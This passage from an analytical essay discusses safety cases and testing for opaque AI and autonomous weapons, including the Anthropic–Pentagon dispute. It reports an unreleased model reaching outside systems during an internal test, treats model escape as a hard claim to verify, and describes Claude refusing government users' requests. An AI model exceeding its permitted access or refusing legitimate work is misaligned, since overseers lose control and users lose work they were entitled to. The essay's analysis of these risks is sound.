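It would be better if the army required more evidence for detectors whose decisions are harder to explain. One whose decisions nobody can explain should have to pass tests in many more kinds of soil, weather and mine casing than an explainable one. The army could still choose the unexplainable detector if it passed those tests.

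Boothby also says testers need a complete list of the factors that can make a system misperform, including bias, hacking and deception by the AI itself, and must test for each one. This may be impossible to do in full, because nobody can write a complete list for a network whose workings they don't understand. His requirement that the system reliably warn its operator when something is wrong is more practical, since testers can cause known faults and count how often the system warns of them, though they can't do this for faults they haven't thought of.

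### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants, and they extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after a fire on one of them, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988.

For an armed drone, the main claim might be that it will not attack civilians on a certain road tonight. This could rest on smaller claims, perhaps that the drone cannot fire outside a marked area, that the villagers have left, that the network mistakes fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one, and that an operator can stop an attack within five seconds. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as a readable program for the first and 3,000 varied trials for the third. None of this requires an explanation of how the network works,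 but a reviewer can see which claims depend on the network.

A long argument can look stronger than it is. If it depends on five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

AI companies have started to use safety cases, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had introduced them. In August it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was also tightening network access and permissions across its research systems. Some claims about such controls are easy to check. If a developer said it could halt any model within a minute, an outsider could test that by timing it.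 It would be much harder to check a claim that a model would not try to escape.

The value of a safety case depends heavily on who reviews it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's own leaders recommended safeguards, senior management could accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversaw the process. By August 2026, OpenAI considered that framework outdated and was rewriting it, according to eWeek. Employees know the system best, but their employer loses money whenever they say no. OpenAI itself has supported California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. An outside reviewer would need full access to the evidence and the power to delay a release, and would not be very independent if the developer could replace them.

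### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, as a supplier, tried to impose its own conditions by refusing to let the Department of War use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that the department wanted permission to use the models "for any lawful purpose".

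Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that such weapons need proper oversight and guardrails, "which don't exist today". He accepted that the weapons might prove critical for national defence and said Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. He did not mention that nobody can fully explain the models. His objection to the weapons therefore rested on reliability and oversight, and better evidence and controls could in principle resolve it even if Claude remained opaque. Greater reliability would not resolve his objection to mass surveillance, because even a perfectly reliable system could be used to spy on everyone.

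A few hours before Amodei's statement, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, told a Google scientist on X that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that it also did not want AI weapons "that operate without human involvement". If so, both sides wanted much the same limits for the moment and disagreed about who should set them. But the military's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, says future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

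On 3 March Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which barred the military's contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a judge in California found that the designation under one law was unlawful and that it unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public statements (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case, and the government has opposed the request (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 18 November 2026).

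The government also based its argument on reliability, but it feared that Claude would refuse to act. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The court found it reasonable to worry that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The same court had temporarily left the designation in place in April, a decision that Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called "a resounding victory for military readiness" in a post quoted by Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

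Opacity mattered in court even though Amodei had not raised it. The *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026) from California records that the government conceded Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left "trust" in the company as the only factor specific to Anthropic. If nobody can read a model to find out when it will refuse an order, the buyer has to rely on testing or the supplier's word. The same is true of every rival model, so opacity alone gave the Pentagon no reason to exclude Claude and keep the others.

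Both fears are reasonable, and a test could examine both. Testers could give each model thousands of realistic tasks and count how often it did something harmful and how often it refused a lawful order. Lowering one error rate may raise the other, since a model that refuses more readily will probably also refuse more lawful orders. Somebody then has to decide how many refused lawful orders to accept for each harmful action prevented. The majority in Washington said that the president and the secretary of war must balance such risks.

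That is a fair view of who should command an army, but it leaves the limits to a department that wants to move quickly. Seventeen former national security officials told the court in October that its ruling could also discourage safeguards. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argue that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to such a designation. But a supplier's contract was never a good substitute for law, because the department can switch to a supplier with fewer conditions and the original supplier can change its mind.

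### Delay, paperwork and rivals

Requirements before use can lead to deaths by delaying a system that works. Suppose a new system would save 100 lives a year if it works as hoped but cause 400 deaths a year if it has a hidden fault, and a government can find out which only by using it for a year. The government could use it everywhere at once, or start with 5% of cases and expand to full use in the second year if it works. Either way, it would withdraw a faulty system after the first year. The table shows the average number of lives saved over the two years.

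| | 70% chance that it works | 90% chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Use it everywhere at once | 20 | 140 |
| Start with 5% of cases | 67.5 | 92.5 |
| Refuse it | 0 | 0 |

With a 90% chance that the system works, the cautious start leads to 47.5 more deaths on average. With a 70% chance, it leads to 47.5 fewer, and at 80% the two approaches are equal. So people who say that delay kills are right about systems with strong evidence behind them, such as the AI that helps radiologists screen for breast cancer, but wrong about a system that has only done well in a simulator. Refusing the system altogether is the worst choice in both columns.

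People can also complete safety paperwork without making a system safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. A 2009 review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed key dangers and left many hazards open or unclassified. The people who wrote and checked it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so they looked for reasons to confirm that belief.

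A good record can lead people to assume that an opaque system is safe. The best protection is to require evidence that could count against the system, such as tests designed by people who want it to fail. A form that every applicant can complete provides little evidence. It also helps if one named official has to sign the approval and loses nothing by refusing. The order on counter-drone systems makes refusal harder by requiring an official who refuses to justify the decision to a central task force.

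Rivals may not accept any of these requirements. Bondar and Mande warn that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every autonomous drone it uses in Ukraine. They also write that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can do everything by itself, so Russia's lead may be smaller than they imply. They recommend testing autonomy now in the military's own exercises and systematically reviewing where it fails. CSIS presents this as a way to catch up, but it would also provide evidence before use. Exercises can't reproduce a real enemy, but they can show whether a weapon ignores a white flag or fires outside its area.

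After that, an army can release a weapon in stages. It might begin at sea or in empty desert, then allow its use near roads. It could let the software find vehicles before letting it attack them, and deploy four drones before deploying a hundred. A named officer should decide on each expansion based on whether the results so far justify it, not on a date, and the weapon should be checked again whenever its software changes. The regulator set a similar limit on Waymo's cars when it barred them from freeways but let them keep driving in the city.

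Limits on place and task are fairly easy to enforce if an ordinary program controls where the drone can fly and whether it can fire. A limit on scale depends more on restraint, because copying software costs almost nothing. If an army has bought 1,000 drones but has permission to use only 50, it will find it very hard to leave the other 950 in a warehouse when it is losing a war.
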